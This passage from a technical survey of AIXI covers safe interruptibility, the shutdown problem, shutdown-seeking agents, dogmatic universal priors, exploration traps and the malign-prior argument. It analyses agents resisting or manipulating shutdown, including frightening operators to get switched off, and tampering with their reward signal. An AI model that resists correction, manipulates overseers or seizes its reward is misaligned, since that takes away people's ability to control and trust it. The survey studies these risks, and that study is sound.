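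*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that any policy can have this rule added to it. However, the interruptions may change what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as would be optimal if it were never interrupted again.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, meets this definition. After each step, it updates its estimate using the reward plus the value of the best next action. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is forced. As a result, Sarsa learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

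Orseau and Armstrong demonstrate this with an agent that can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to another state and earn 1 per step. Future rewards again lose half their weight with each step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. But if an interruption in the other state costs the agent a step's reward at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to move, while Sarsa learns to stay. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen by itself.

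These proofs assume finitely many states and no traps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, but that a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

Orseau and Armstrong also studied a universal agent that Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. They made it explore more often and proved that its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted policy goes to zero. The proof doesn't cover AIXI, which explores too little to guarantee optimal behaviour in the long run. At step $t$, the modified agent obeys the button with probability $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, which is about 93% after a million steps. An operator who keeps pressing the button will soon succeed, because each step is a new random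 draw.

They present this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent will resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The counterexample is narrower than that claim, because in their model an interrupted agent continues to act and receive percepts. The theorem doesn't cover cutting the agent's power, which stops both and is death in Martin and colleagues' sense.

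### Indifference, wanting shutdown and helping with it

An agent that doesn't resist an interruption may still do nothing to make one possible. If the off switch lies on the shortest route to its next box, a safely interruptible robot may drive over it. The robot also ignores interruptions it could prepare for. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent whose operators stop it every night at 2 a.m. It ought to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come might start a delicate job at 1:59. They think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

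According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, some earlier work tried to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals, while safe interruptibility makes them indifferent to changes in their policy. An operator can safely take the robot out of the rain, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the robot would accept a new goal.

Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it goes further and cooperates with correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the usual requirements. The agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. An agent that wants to be shut down is different again:

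| Agent | Someone presses the button | The button breaks | Nobody wants to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists shutdown | Tries to block it | Leaves it broken | Works |
| Indifferent to shutdown | Stops | Leaves it broken | Works |
| Wants shutdown | Stops | Repairs it, in order to use it | Tries to get shut down |
| Helps with shutdown | Stops | Repairs it or reports it | Works |

### Why exact indifference is hard to achieve

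Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. In the setting of the first theorem, as Thorstad restates it, an agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. The agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

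The agent on 0.2 a step shows how this works. Suppose someone will press the button with a probability of 10%, and the agent can change this to 1% or 99% at no cost:

| Action | Chance of a press | Value at 0.2 a step | Value at −0.8 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 1% | 0.198 | −0.792 |
| Leave alone | 10% | 0.18 | −0.72 |
| Press | 99% | 0.002 | −0.008 |

In this example, leaving the button alone is the best option only if carrying on is worth exactly 0. No choice of reward range can reliably keep the value of carrying on at 0, because that value changes with the agent's situation.

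Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it shows catastrophe is likely. Most of its six assumptions are standard conditions on rational choice. He disputes only the assumption that the agent cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it tampered with the button. An agent that respects human preferences might well care about tampering once someone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to shut down also gives the agent reason to suspect that carrying on would be disastrous, so it may prefer to stop.

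This is a good reply for agents that learn what people value, such as Dewey's, if they have learned it well enough. It doesn't help with AIXI, which treats a request only as evidence about future rewards. For an agent that receives a reward of 0.2 per step, an urgent request is mainly evidence that someone is about to press the button.

### Agents that prefer to be shut down

Martin and colleagues suggested using AIXI's preference for death. If AIXI received only negative rewards, it would work to make them less negative until it was competent enough to destroy itself. It would then do so, ideally before it became dangerous. Designers would not have to specify in advance which abilities are too dangerous. Making all rewards negative would also remove the motive behind Cohen's scenario, in which an agent seizes power to protect its reward signal. If the highest possible reward is −0.1, even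 perfect control of the signal is worse than death.

But this tripwire responds to the agent's ability to die, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A clumsy robot could destroy itself on its first day, while a powerful system with no access to its own hardware might do a great deal of damage before it found a way to stop. AIXI also has reason to try more drastic methods when one keeps failing. Each time it survives a method that it expected to be fatal half the time, the odds that the method works fall by half, so ten failures reduce them about a thousandfold. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

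In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) developed the idea independently of AIXI and proposed building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They claim that developers could do this with reinforcement learning, that the goal would avoid some of the dangerous subgoals that other final goals encourage, and that it would create tripwires for monitoring dangerous capabilities. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines when shutdown should be an AI's primary goal, and cites both earlier proposals.

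The main objection is that such an agent may manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step it runs. Its operators will shut it down when it finishes a job that takes 100 steps, but would do so at once if it frightened them, which takes 5 steps. It would lose 100 points by doing the job and only 5 by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection. But to get useful work from the agent, the operators have to keep the off switch out of its reach, because otherwise it would switch itself off before doing any. This gives it a reason to put pressure on them that it wouldn't have if it could switch itself off. If it also wants to stay off, it has a reason to harm anyone who might restart it.

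Thorstad thinks it is good for an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions are about to lead to a catastrophe. But a shutdown-seeking agent does this whether or not there is any danger, so people can learn very little about the danger from its behaviour.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent will choose the better of two ten-step futures, but has no preference between a ten-step future and a hundred-step one. Adding a constant to every reward no longer affects the agent's preferences, because it changes the value of all futures of the same length by the same amount. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible for each length of game, while choosing at random between the available lengths. The agents learned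 to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game, and pressing a button adds three steps in which it can collect 99 more. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Adding coins to the extra steps can make the loss as large as one likes, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It is serious if useful work often requires an agent to keep itself running. If operators usually decide how long the agent runs, it should seldom face such a choice and would lose much less.

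## How the choice of universal prior decides what AIXI does

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine $U$, which Hutter's definition leaves open. This choice makes little difference in the long run for a system that only predicts, but for an agent that acts, it can outweigh everything the agent ever learns. For example, an AIXI that has always stayed away from a cliff keeps the odds its prior gave that the fall would be fatal.

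### Why prediction works on any machine

Suppose we build Solomonoff's predictor on two machines, $U$ and $V$. Because $V$ is universal, it can run any program written for $U$ once it has a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates $U$'s programs for $V$. If the compiler is 50 bits long, every hypothesis needs at most 50 more bits on $V$ than on $U$, so its starting weight on $V$ is at most $2^{50}$ times smaller. That factor is enormous, but it stays the same however long the predicted sequence becomes.

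On $U$, the predictor makes at most about 100 errors on a sequence that a 100-bit program can print, since each error removes about half of the remaining weight. On $V$, the limit rises to about 150. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program lengths, usually treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

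The constant can still be too large for the limit to be useful. If the shortest program on some machine has a million bits, the limit doesn't rule out errors in any of the first million predictions.

### An agent sees only the results of what it does

A predictor finds out after every bit whether its guess was right, and the guess doesn't affect what it sees. An agent, by contrast, sees only the result of the action it took. Someone who takes the train to work every day learns how late it usually runs but nothing about the bus. If they avoid the bus because they wrongly believe it never comes, they won't discover their mistake.

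Hutter proved that the reward AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the reward that policy earns, whichever universal machine it uses. AIXI doesn't learn in this way about actions it avoids. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave absurdly. They showed that the choice of prior can affect AIXI's behaviour without the constant limit that applies to Solomonoff induction's prediction errors.

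### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, such as always pressing the left button. Now imagine a world $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays a reward of 0, and it continues to do so forever. Leike and Hutter combine the two into a new mixture:

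$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every environment in ξ still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too, and some universal machine produces it. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows, and only their ratio affects the agent's choices.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, which rescale to about 99.01% and 0.99%. Suppose that the left button pays 0.02 per step and that the right button would pay 1. Measured as an average reward per step, the agent's options are:

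| Plan | If $\nu$ is true (99.01%) | If ξ is right (0.99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing left | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Press right | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.0099 |

AIXI therefore presses left and gives up 98% of the reward it could have earned. It follows $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01 per step. If it expects less than that, it has little reward to lose and may try something else.

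Experience doesn't weaken the agent's belief in $\nu$. While the agent presses left, $\nu$ and ξ give every percept the same probability, so Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by the same number. After a million steps, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of $\nu$. A single press of the right button could refute $\nu$, but AIXI never presses it. Leike and Hutter call this prior "dogmatic" because the risk of losing all future reward makes the agent follow whatever policy the prior favours.

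For any computable policy $\pi$, some universal prior makes AIXI imitate $\pi$ and earn almost exactly what $\pi$ earns in every environment. For example, one such prior makes AIXI do nothing.

In his thesis, Leike pairs each environment with its own punishing variant, so that the construction also works when the agent's hypotheses do not include their own mixture. Any agent that plans with Bayesian beliefs, not just AIXI, can therefore have a dogmatic prior if its hypotheses include worlds where some mistakes are permanent. Hutter had proved that such an agent learns to act optimally if it considers only finite worlds in which every state remains reachable and looks further ahead as it gets older. If its horizon stays fixed, a dogmatic prior can still keep it from acting optimally in these worlds.

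### Guessing every third bit

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a task that AIXI should do well. The agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, for an average reward of 1/3. This is well above 0.01, so AIXI follows $\pi$ and does worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

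On-policy learning ensures that AIXI comes to predict its own rewards, so it can tell which of its guesses will fail. It could then give the opposite answer, but it doesn't, because it expects any departure from $\pi$ to end its rewards for good.

The threat does not deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. When it foresees that $\pi$'s guess will fail, it expects almost nothing from obeying, so even a 1% chance that the other answer will earn a reward is worth taking. The other answer is correct, and the reward the agent receives rules out $\nu$. A short horizon similarly made other agents less tempted to tamper with their reward.

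### A prior that makes every action equally good

The indifference prior applies to an agent that has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and chooses between two actions. Each program on the altered machine begins with $m$ bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

With two buttons and a lifetime of two cycles, the possible strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where each bit controls whether the buttons are swapped in one cycle. For every program in which left gives the reward in the first cycle, there is an equally long one in which right does, so the agent expects the same reward from both buttons. If left does give the reward, the agent learns nothing about the second cycle, because a separate bit controls that swap. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour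 depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. The altered machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it must be built for a specific agent lifetime. If that lifetime increases but the machine stays the same, the proof no longer applies.

### Are these machines unnatural?

Leike and Hutter write that the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural", and one could object that nobody would choose them. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require short compilers in both directions between the machine and an ordinary reference machine, since short compilers limit how much program lengths can differ between the two.

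The dogmatic machine does well on this test. It can run ordinary programs after a prefix of at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The compiler in the other direction has to describe $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the reference machine, plus a constant number of bits. Simple policies such as "always press left" or doing nothing have very short descriptions, so a strict limit on compiler length might permit dogmatism about them while ruling out dogmatism about a chess champion's policy.

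These 7 bits can determine everything an agent does, but they would hardly matter to a predictor, because they raise the upper bound on its number of errors by at most about 7.

Leike adds a third prior, which disables AIXI*tl*, the computable substitute that relies on a theorem prover to choose its policy. Before running each program as usual, the altered machine spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like the original. But the theorem prover can't prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The prover therefore verifies no policies, and AIXI*tl* has none to choose from.

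| Prior | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the altered one | What a compiler in the other direction must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $m$, the agent's lifetime | $m$ |
| Dogmatic, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | At most 7 | $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ |
| Gödel | 0 | The system of arithmetic |

The test excludes the indifference prior for an agent with a long lifetime, because a lifetime of a million cycles requires a million extra bits. It can't exclude the Gödel prior by the first measure. The test also depends on a reference machine, which somebody has to choose too.

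In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by measuring how natural each universal machine is. He considered how likely each machine is to simulate each other one, with shorter compilers making a simulation more likely. He hoped to use the long-run share of time spent on each machine when moving repeatedly between machines with these probabilities. The attempt failed because no stable distribution exists.

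Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice either, because the designer still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that have a prior over machines as well as over programs. If that prior includes every universal machine, the resulting predictors are equivalent as a class to ordinary Solomonoff predictors. The paper presents this equivalence as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines. If a class of machines with desirable properties exists, there must be limits on the weights its members can assign.

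### Two kinds of optimality that lose their force

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had earlier proved this for AIXI under any universal prior, which had seemed to give AIXI a merit that didn't depend on the choice of prior.

Every policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Suppose another policy does better than $\pi$ in one environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Construct a second environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ would and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because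 it only has to store one history and one action. Even a robot that walks into walls all day is Pareto optimal, since some computable environment rewards only that behavior.

The Legg–Hutter score seems more promising because its universal prior gives little weight to such contrived worlds, but AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same prior as the score. We can construct a world in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this world has 99% of the weight in the score, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

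Even with an ordinary score, if AIXI has a dogmatic prior and $\pi$ is close to the worst possible policy, AIXI's score is close to the minimum. Similarly, some universal prior gives a policy of doing nothing almost the highest score available. Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike replies that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, in which a policy is optimal only with respect to some prior.

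The more recent *From AGI to ASI* still defends the prior, calling it "not an arbitrary choice" and basing it on first principles. It claims that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, not that AIXI earns the most in every environment. That claim is correct and consistent with the results above. But the first principles justify only a preference for short programs, and a program's length depends on the choice of machine. An AIXI that does nothing because of a dogmatic machine is optimal in the same sense, under that machine's prior.

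### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it has little data and must rely on its prior. It may then never gather the evidence that would correct the prior.

This can happen without a strange prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. It assigns probability 1/4 to the risky action giving 1 from the start. Trying the risky action once at the start, and switching to the safe one if it fails, is worth $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.45 \approx 0.59$, compared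 with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action, so the agent should explore.

Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the risky action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. One more attempt is worth at most $\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.46$, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. The agent never tries the risky action again, so it will miss the better reward if it becomes available at step 200. Orseau, who first proved that AIXI can stop exploring like this, called it the "good enough effect".

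BayesExp solves this by adding bursts of knowledge-seeking to AIXI's policy. Its long-run guarantee holds for every universal prior, provided the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a single forbidden action that settled whether $\nu$ is real would provide about 0.08 bits of information. BayesExp's threshold for exploring eventually falls below that, so it presses the right button.

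An agent using Thompson sampling instead draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture, and eventually one of these draws leads the agent to press the right button. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment of its class, without any condition on the horizon.

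The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose a machine has 1,001 levers. The first is known to give a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever loses 10 units of reward compared with the best lever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling has a better long-run guarantee, but it tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one and loses about 500 units.

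### Agents that try everything

A bad choice in that example loses the agent one unit of reward, but in an environment where some mistakes are irreversible, it can lose the agent all future reward. Leike and Hutter already noted that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues turned this concern into a theorem about asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, the value such an agent achieves approaches the best achievable from its current situation. The theorem shows that if the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent will either be destroyed or become so restricted that it has no way to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call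 the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world can always find some way to come to harm.

The proof relies on the kind of contrived world that made Pareto optimality trivial. Suppose an agent jumps off things three times and then never again. Some computable world would give it exactly the same experience, but a fourth jump there would bring maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't stop at three jumps, or at any other number. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%. The strongest form of asymptotic optimality implies this result. The weaker form, which allows occasional lapses, implies a slightly weaker result that covers only dangers the agent meets regularly.

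The theorem covers BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, and for both it holds even without the assumption about maximal reward. One of its authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it "seems like reasonable behavior" for AIXI to give up on exploration.

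Asymptotic optimality is also a poor standard for agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does from then on is optimal. Leike credits Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that an agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

This weakens the case for exploration as a cure. Suppose one AIXI avoids the right button because its prior wrongly predicts harm, and another avoids a real cliff. Neither can learn whether its prediction is correct while it avoids the action. A rule that forces the first agent to press the button would also force the second to step off the cliff. Without outside help, only the agent's prior can distinguish the two cases. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring, which provides information the agent could not safely gather alone.

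### What happens to the safety arguments

Several arguments about AIXI's behaviour hold only for some priors, a condition that is not always stated. In Cohen's argument about tampering, the agent holds a piece of paper in front of its camera to test whether it can control its reward. An agent that earns 0.8 per cycle by honest work and cares about the next million cycles would gain at most 200,000 units from perfect control of its reward signal. If it has a dogmatic prior built around honest work, it expects a 99% chance of losing all future reward as soon as it picks up the paper, an expected loss of about 792,000 units. It will therefore never run the test, however plausible it finds the idea that reward comes from the camera.

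With a dogmatic prior built around tampering, the same agent would tamper from the first day. So the claim that AIXI would take over its reward signal is not true for every universal machine. Ring and Orseau's comparison still holds for every prior: an agent confident enough that it can control its reward will prefer to do so. But whether AIXI ever becomes that confident depends on the machine. Claims about what AIXI expects from death, or from an off switch it has never used, may also fail for some machines, as may the later argument that some hypotheses in the universal prior could manipulate a predictor.

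The dogmatic prior is of little use as a safety measure, although some cautious agents do rely on expecting a bad outcome. An AIXI with a fully dogmatic prior does no better than the policy $\pi$ that the prior deters it from leaving. A designer who could write down a safe and useful $\pi$ could run it directly instead of using AIXI.

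## The argument that the universal prior contains manipulative hypotheses

A dogmatic prior requires an oddly built machine, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that even an ordinary machine can give a dangerous, or in his word "malign", prior. Some short programs describe whole worlds in which intelligent beings may evolve. If these beings work out that someone elsewhere is predicting with a universal prior, they could make their own world output correct predictions for a long time, and then a false one when it matters. Christiano thought that when someone uses the prior for an important decision, such programs probably hold more of its weight than any others.

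The universal prior contains these programs without anyone adding them. As Leike and Hutter note, the choice of machine changes program lengths only by a constant. A world that is simple on one ordinary machine should therefore be fairly simple on another. The argument also applies to Solomonoff's predictor, which a dogmatic prior would hardly affect.

The debate has taken place mostly on internet forums. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. The fullest account, by Mark Xu, relies on rough estimates rather than proofs.

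### How another world could be the shortest description

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) imagines a version of Python in which every letter of code has to appear ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs such text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. Xu thinks the shortest description of our observations might similarly work by simulating another world.

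*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes using a universal predictor to get an answer early. A person would think for a year in a sealed room and then send out an answer. People who don't want to wait could give the predictor data from a sensor and have it predict the next bits.

A program could predict the answer by simulating the person and the room, but it would have to describe a human brain in detail. A program that simulates the whole universe from its simple beginning and then specifies where the person is might be shorter. A third kind of program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output the answer.

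The third kind can only be short if a short program can contain reasoners. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and that 2 bytes could specify what to output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte figure is the most doubtful, because 8 bytes allow $2^{64}$ starting patterns and Xu has no evidence that any of them would lead to intelligent life.

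The inhabitants would next have to discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their world is among the hypotheses of anyone who uses a universal prior. They could then look for simple worlds that contain such users and work out what the users want to predict. To influence a prediction, they would change the part of their own world that the program outputs. We could in principle do the same. For example, some program simulates our universe and, from 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could control its predictions by moving iron, although the program is too long to have much weight.

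Finally, the inhabitants would predict correctly until they reached a decision worth influencing. Xu argues that the program needs no extra instruction, and so no extra length, to start lying at that point, because it contains only the laws and starting state of a world, and the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves. In the sealed-room case, they would reproduce all the sensor data so far, then replace the person's answer with advice to run a program that serves the inhabitants' aims.

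### Comparing the weights

The inhabitants have little influence unless their program's weight is at least comparable to that of the direct hypothesis, which simulates our universe and reads off the sensor. The numbers below are illustrative, and only the 128 bits come from Xu.

| What the description has to include | Direct hypothesis | Manipulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Which world the sensor is in | 500 bits | 500 bits |
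| The other world and what to output from it | 0 | 128 bits |
| Which sensor | 270 bits | 30 bits |
| That the inhabitants attempt this at all | 0 | 10 bits |
| Total | 770 bits | 668 bits |

The direct hypothesis needs about 270 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe. Most of those cubic metres are empty space, which doesn't interest the inhabitants. If they consider only a billion sensors that feed important decisions, picking one takes 30 bits. The last 10 bits allow for only one such civilization in a thousand making the attempt, a penalty Christiano considered minor.

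The manipulative hypothesis is 102 bits shorter, so it starts with $2^{102}$ times the weight of the direct one. Both have predicted all the data correctly, so Bayes's rule leaves these odds unchanged until the crucial prediction. But if 100 bits were enough to describe the sensor's location, the direct hypothesis would need only 600 bits, making it 68 bits shorter than the manipulative one.

Christiano calls the inhabitants' saving the "anthropic update". Xu suggests that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors the inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Those figures imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits, far less than the 128 bits needed to specify their own world. For the argument to work, the inhabitants must also save many bits by ignoring all the places where nobody is predicting anything.

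Xu also estimates that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is using this prior, on this machine, for an important decision. He concludes that a thousand bytes to specify another world would hardly matter. But the manipulative hypothesis has to get the same facts right, so the million bytes favor it only if the inhabitants can supply those facts in fewer bytes.

### Locating the observer

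Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because the inhabitants also have to specify which planet and which predictor they mean, but he partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's predictor does not assume that it is running on a computer, so its hypotheses include ones in which its data comes from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so most of the location needs no further description. Wyeth is unsure whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe their world.

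Running more simulations does not obviously help them. Wei Dai, in a comment Wyeth quotes, imagines a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of our world. But a program has to specify which simulation it outputs, and choosing among a trillion takes 40 bits. Each simulation therefore gets about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have, so all of them together weigh about as much as one would alone.

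Michael Cohen, who made the argument about the camera and the piece of paper, pointed out that a program could make the anthropic update without any inhabitants. It would go through possible worlds and consider only sensors that feed important uses of a universal prior. In the table, this program does not need the 128 bits for the other world or the 10 bits for its inhabitants' decision. It gets more weight than the manipulative hypothesis if it can describe "an important use of a universal prior" in fewer than 138 bits.

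Christiano doubts that it can, because he expects that describing a computing language within itself takes far more bits than describing the simplest worlds that can contain life. Cohen replies that the inhabitants of those worlds face the same overhead, since their world also has to give rise to a computation that represents the prior. Neither has calculated these description lengths, which could easily decide which hypothesis has more weight.

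### Controlling an output they can't see

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants of a simulated world cannot tell from inside it which part the program outputs. In his example, a small machine has 80 output instructions, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are therefore $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If the inhabitants have to guess the whole rule, their hypothesis in the table grows from 668 to 795 bits, which makes it longer than the direct one.

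Christiano answers that the agents don't need to know the rule, because they can act on many possible outputs at once, for instance by building huge structures that a wide range of rules would pick up. They would control only a tiny share of all the rules, but he is confident that a much smaller share happens to record one particular camera on Earth. Cohen thinks sensible agents would not use resources on blind guesses like these, so a program would need extra bits to make them do it.

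The simplest output rules also start reading at time zero, before any life exists. Xu replies that a large starting time can have a short description, and that the direct hypothesis needs a late starting time too.

### Computing power and motive

A universal prior does not penalize hypotheses for computing time, but the inhabitants have to do their research with whatever computing power their world provides. Xu grants that simulating other worlds might take more resources than the influence is worth to them, but he expects that inhabitants of worlds with plenty of computing power could spare the resources.

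The blogger nostalgebraist raised a deeper problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable world can calculate it or simulate someone who uses it. At best, the inhabitants can simulate people who use an approximation. If that approximation includes the inhabitants' own world, they are simulating a world that simulates theirs, and each layer runs more slowly than the one above. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their output, that moment may be long past in their own world.

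A reply to nostalgebraist compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess and exploit the signals the government trusts without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. The analogy shows that people can manipulate a process without simulating it. But rough guesses may not be enough here, because the inhabitants have to match a long record of data exactly before they can mislead anyone.

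Civilizations that could try to manipulate the prior may also have little to gain. They never find out whether an attempt worked, and Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other mathematical worlds is a philosophical mistake. If many civilizations try to push the same decision in different directions, their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest interested world may dominate. If a hundred worlds are equally simple instead, each could make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which would reduce the weight of each one's hypothesis by about 7 bits.

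### Penalizing slow programs

The manipulative programs have to run for so long that one could penalize them by changing the prior to favor fast programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* lists the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, among the approximations of Solomonoff induction. In Xu's description, the speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time counts as one more bit of length.

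A manipulative program must run until life evolves in its simulated universe and the inhabitants discover physics and simulate other worlds. Xu thinks this running time might be enough for other programs to outweigh it. But the penalty is only logarithmic in running time, so to lose its 102-bit lead in the table, the manipulative program would have to run $2^{102}$ (about $5 \times 10^{30}$) times as long as the direct program. The direct program is also slow, because it simulates a universe to predict one sensor.

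A strict time limit would exclude the manipulative worlds, but one commenter on Wyeth's post points out that it would usually exclude our own universe too. The predictor would then have to rely on shortcuts, and some might be efficient learning programs with their own goals. Xu reports a similar argument by Evan Hubinger. A fast program may search for a neural network and then run the one it finds. Finding a fast network can take longer than finding a slow one, so a penalty on total time can favor a network that wastes computation, possibly to pursue its own goals.

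According to nostalgebraist, the inhabitants could influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to do so, while they could reason about a fast, practical prior but have little influence on it. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, disagrees about practical priors. She thinks a powerful AI could infer in general terms what simulators would want, without simulating them.

Xu also suggests letting precise historical data determine which universal machine the predictor uses. The inhabitants would then have to simulate our history in detail to learn whether the machine favors their world. He estimates that this would remove 20 to 30 bits of their advantage, but not the saving from ignoring empty space.

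### Why a small number of errors can be too many

Solomonoff's bound on the number of wrong predictions seems to guarantee protection against such manipulation. If the shortest program for the data has 668 bits, the predictor might make several hundred errors in total, even over a billion predictions.

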